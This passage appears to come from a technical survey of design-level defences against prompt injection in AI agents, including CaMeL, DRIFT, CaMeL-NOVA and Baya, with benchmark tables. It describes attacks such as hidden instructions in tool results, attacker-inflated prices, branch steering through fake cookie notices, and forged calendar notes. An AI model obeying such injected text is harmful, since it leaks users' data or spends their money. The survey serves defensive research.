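Another way to apply the principle is to disable the dangerous tools once the agent reads something untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the security this provides. It compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can't learn anything about the user's data from it that they couldn't learn from the reference agent.

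Suppose that when the agent first reads untrusted data, it permanently loses every tool that an injection could call. According to the theorem, injections then add no leaks, whatever text the attacker writes. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the model's decision about when to obey doesn't depend on the user's secrets. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their exact timing. It covers only leaked information, so it doesn't rule out injections that waste the user's money.

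Under this guarantee, the trip agent would lose the tools for buying tickets and sending email as soon as it read the flight list, so it could never finish the task. Dongol points out that the definition doesn't account for this problem, because an agent that isn't allowed to do anything still counts as secure. A low rate of successful attacks therefore means little unless the agent also completes its tasks.

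### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), leaves the tools available but restricts how the agent can use them. It follows the code-then-execute pattern and adds checks on the data:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the language as a restricted subset of Python.
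2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The privileged model doesn't see the data that the tools return.
3. When the program needs to interpret untrusted text, the interpreter calls a quarantined model without tools and stores its answer in a variable.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the data in the call came from and whether a policy allows that use.

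A program for the trip might look like this, with the dates, the price limits and the client's address all taken from the user's request:

```
flights = search_flights(dates)
if calendar_is_busy(dates):
    stop("The dates clash with a meeting")
hotel = reserve_hotel(dates, hotel_limit)
ticket = buy_ticket(cheapest(flights), ticket_limit)
send_email(client_address, itinerary(hotel, ticket))
```

If a hotel's description demands a second email, nothing happens, because the program has no line that would send one.

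The data checks in the fourth step are harder to get right. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a CaMeL policy that, roughly, allows a money transfer only if the user named the recipient and the recipient may see all the details. This is too strict if the user asks the agent to pay a company's bill and the payee appears only in the company's email. The policy can also be too loose. If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online, an attacker could inflate the price, and the policy would still allow the transfer because the recipient is correct.

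### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that simulates banking, travel booking, office work and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 629 tests in which the data contains injected instructions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it in *DRIFT* to compare CaMeL with their own system, which lets the plan change under rules. The table shows the results, in percent, for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

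| Agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6 | 48.3 | 30.7 |
| CaMeL | 38.4 | 35.4 | 0.0 |
| DRIFT, plan fixed | 43.2 | 36.2 | 2.1 |
| DRIFT, checked changes allowed | 58.5 | 45.8 | 5.4 |
| DRIFT, full system | 57.3 | 50.9 | 1.4 |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but its task completion rate without attacks was about 25 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's. It also used about seven times as many tokens.

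DRIFT begins with a plan that a model writes from the user's request alone. The plan contains the shortest sequence of tool calls that should work, with a checklist of what each call's arguments must satisfy. If the user asked for a flight from Paris to London, for instance, the checklist rules out a flight to New York. When the agent wants to make a call outside the plan, DRIFT first classifies the tool:

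- If the tool only reads data, the call may run.
- If it changes data or affects an outside party, a model judges whether the call fits the user's original request. If it does, DRIFT adds the call to the plan.
- If it doesn't, DRIFT asks the user. The tests counted this as a refusal.

The full system also has another model remove any instructions in the tool results that conflict with the user's request.

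Allowing checked changes to the plan recovered about 15 of the 20 points of task completion that the fixed plan had lost, but raised the rate of successful attacks by about three points. Removing suspicious instructions then brought that rate below the fixed plan's. Some reads can still leak private data under the rule for reads.

The zero for CaMeL and the 1.4% for DRIFT are also different kinds of result. Hidden text can't add a step to a CaMeL program, however an attacker words it. DRIFT's figure comes from a standard attack, and its model for removing suspicious instructions has to read the attacker's text. When Li and colleagues aimed attacks at this model, the success rate rose only to about 2%, but they optimised the stronger of these attacks on just a few sampled cases. Xiang and colleagues think an attacker who adapts to DRIFT may still be able to mislead it.

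### Why the fixed plan lost so many tasks

DRIFT's fixed plan lowered task completion by 20 points, probably mostly because of poor plans or overly strict checklists. A fixed plan would also be expected to fail when the agent has to discover the next step along the way, but *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only six such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. Losing all six would lower completion by about six points. In the DRIFT experiments, the fixed plan kept up on tasks of one or two calls and fell behind sharply from three calls on.

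If this is right, better planners should recover much of the loss. GPT-4o-mini is a weak planner by late 2026 standards, and results from newer models look better, at least where the agent has well-defined tools.

### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking has no such tools. A planner that can't see the screen doesn't know where the buttons are or whether a cookie notice is covering the page. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this setting by having the planner write many branches in advance. At each branch, their system, CaMeL-NOVA, works as follows:

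1. A quarantined model describes the screen.
2. A second quarantined call compares the description with a condition from the plan, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and answers yes or no.
3. The interpreter takes the branch that the planner wrote for that answer.

The resulting plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo plans. Roughly half of the steps in a plan never ran because they covered situations that didn't arise.

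On OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, the system reportedly kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but this figure allows five attempts per task. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve without the defence, the system, using fixed plans, solved 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five. Outside a simulator, the first attempt usually matters most. The undefended agent was also limited to 15 steps, which cut its score from a published 58.1% to 37.7%, so the loss would probably be larger compared with an agent without that limit.

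Foerster and colleagues also report a gain of up to 19% for small models, which again depends on repeated attempts. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open-weight model, solved about 60 of 339 tasks without the defence. With fixed plans, it solved 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three attempts.

The choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of screen-reading model. With the same planning method, three very different screen-reading models scored within about three points of each other. Of nine planners tested on 17 tasks, GPT-5 did best, completing 12. Telling the planner to check each assumption and explaining how to handle routine obstacles such as cookie notices also raised success within three attempts from 11 of 60 tasks to 35.

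An attacker can't add steps to these plans but can influence which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can trick the agent into clicking it, which opens another website. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each answer, but some attacks got past each check.

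Fixing the plan also guarantees less when the steps are clicks, because a click at given coordinates could close a notice or confirm a purchase, depending on what is on the screen. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* that agents should use named operations, such as "search products", whose effects are known before the plan runs.

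### Planning for websites

Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built a web agent of this kind, called Baya:

1. Before any task, developers build a list of operations for each website, with their arguments, effects and possible errors.
2. A model reads the user's request and the list, writes a Python program and tests it on simulated responses.
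3. A separate process runs the program on the live website.
4. If the program fails, the model receives its own code and a restricted error message. It can then rewrite the program, up to three times.

The fourth step lets the agent replan without reading the website's content. The agent can learn that a call was missing a quantity, for example, but not what a product review said. Chow and colleagues assume that error messages never repeat text written by outsiders, and this step is safe only if that is true.

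Baya was compared with two agents that chose each step after reading the last result. One had Baya's operations and a browser, and the other had only a browser. The completion rates cover 581 tasks on simulated websites from WebArena Verified. The injections come from WASP, a separate security benchmark.

| Agent | Tasks completed, % | Injections that influenced the agent, % | Cost per task | Seconds per task |
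|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8 | 0.0 | $0.70 | 327 |
| Step by step, with operations | 66.7 | 16.2 | $0.34 | 87 |
| Step by step, browser only | 55.1 | 25.5 | $0.16 | 60 |

Baya completed more tasks than the step-by-step agent with the same operations, but much of the gap came from one website, a discussion forum, where Baya led by about 40 points or more with all three models tested. Its lead was 11 points across all four sites, but only about four points without the forum. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the step-by-step agent did better on both shopping sites. This may be because some tasks that take one click on the page, such as on "Reorder", take a series of Baya's operations.

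The security figures count injections that influenced what the agent did along the way, even if the attacker's final goal failed. Injections often influenced the step-by-step agents, but the attacker's final goal succeeded in only one combination of model, agent and website, in 5.6% of tests, and never against Baya. Baya completed fewer of the users' own tasks in some of the security tests. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the forum, it completed 61%, compared with 92% and 100% for the other two agents.

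Baya writes and tests a program for every task, which makes it slower and more expensive, unlike the whole-plan agents that saved tokens on lookups. It could spread the cost by reusing programs for common tasks. The lists of operations are a bigger obstacle, because developers have to build them by hand and keep them up to date. If an agent built them by exploring a live website, hidden text on the site could corrupt the operations that later plans rely on.

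*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) proposes replacing text that outsiders could have written with labelled placeholders, so the agent can still see the rest of the page and replan after each action. Chow and colleagues compared this masking agent with Baya on GitLab, a site for managing code. No attack succeeded against either system, but the masking agent completed 75.3% of the ordinary tasks and Baya completed 92.9%. Masking also cost about $4 per task, and developers have to specify which parts of each website are untrusted.

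### Which tasks can an agent plan before it reads anything?

Piet and colleagues sort web tasks into three classes. In the first, a program can do everything without a language model, such as adding the best-rated headphones under $200 to a shopping cart. In the second, the steps are fixed, but a quarantined model has to interpret some text, for instance to summarise reviews. In the third, the steps depend on the data, as when a user says "read my emails and complete all the action items".

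Six annotators classified the 860 tasks in WebArena, the benchmark that Chow and colleagues took their tasks from. They put 81% in the first class, 19% in the second and none in the third. However, they judged only whether someone could write a suitable program. They also assumed every website offered a complete list of operations, but the forum's programming interface supports only 33% of the forum's tasks.

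*AgentDyn* reports the opposite result. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, code management and everyday errands, and all require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. They also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page's prompt to log in first. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. It also stopped every attack, but that is expected of an agent that completes no tasks.

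DRIFT did better. Agents using it with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 30–37% of the tasks, compared with 52–60% for undefended agents. It cut the rate of successful attacks from 12–38% to 1–3%. Even this more flexible defence reduced the number of tasks the agents completed by more than a quarter, and by nearly half with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Neither benchmark shows how often real users need an agent to replan. WebArena mostly contains well-defined requests, while Li and colleagues wrote every *AgentDyn* task to require replanning. Each side also built a system that does well by its own measure. Piet and Chow worked on both the WebArena analysis and Baya, and Hao Li led both DRIFT and *AgentDyn*.

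Some *AgentDyn* tasks might also fit a fixed plan if the planner's instructions described what to expect. A login page is as predictable as a cookie notice, and Foerster and colleagues improved their plans considerably by describing such routines in the instructions. But when the agent's next steps are in an email, no one can write them into the plan before reading it.

### Can branches replace replanning?

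Branches work when the planner can foresee the possible results. The trip program could try the following week if the calendar shows a clash, and a loop could check ten weeks without needing ten branches. As Piet and colleagues point out, the length of such a program depends on the logic of the task, not on how many results the websites might return. Plans for operating a computer through its screen need far more branches because much more can vary.

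Xiang and colleagues argue that branches can't cover everything. Their simplest example is an agent that collects sales figures from a web service whose address has changed. Baya could recover if its list included the new operation, but it couldn't read the updated documentation. A harder example is an agent that fixes failing software tests. Each failure determines what to look at next, and each fix can cause a different failure, so a planner would have to anticipate every possible bug. More branches also give an attacker more paths to choose from.

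For these tasks, Xiang and colleagues want agents to replan, but they would strictly limit what the model approving a new plan can see. That model would read a structured record of the task and the proposed change, not the web page or log that prompted the change. If the sales agent proposed switching to a new address, the approving model would judge whether that address fits the user's request. This makes injections harder but still possible, because the proposal comes from a model that read the untrusted text. The researchers accept that such a system can't offer a complete guarantee.

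An agent can also get much of the benefit of an observation without reading any text. For the booking assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a calendar tool that returns free time slots but not event descriptions. The trip agent could then replan freely around the clash. Someone might make Tuesday look busy by sending a fake invitation, but couldn't use it to tell the agent anything else.

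This doesn't help if the important information is in the text, as with the note about the client's closed office. The program could use a quarantined model to check whether any calendar note gives a reason not to travel, and stop if one does. Chow and colleagues propose that Baya return control to the user when a program meets something it can't handle, so that any new instructions come from the user. An attacker could still write a false note to stop the booking, or make the quarantined model ignore a real one. But a false note would only waste some of the user's time, and ignoring a real one would at worst lead the agent to book the trip the user had asked for.
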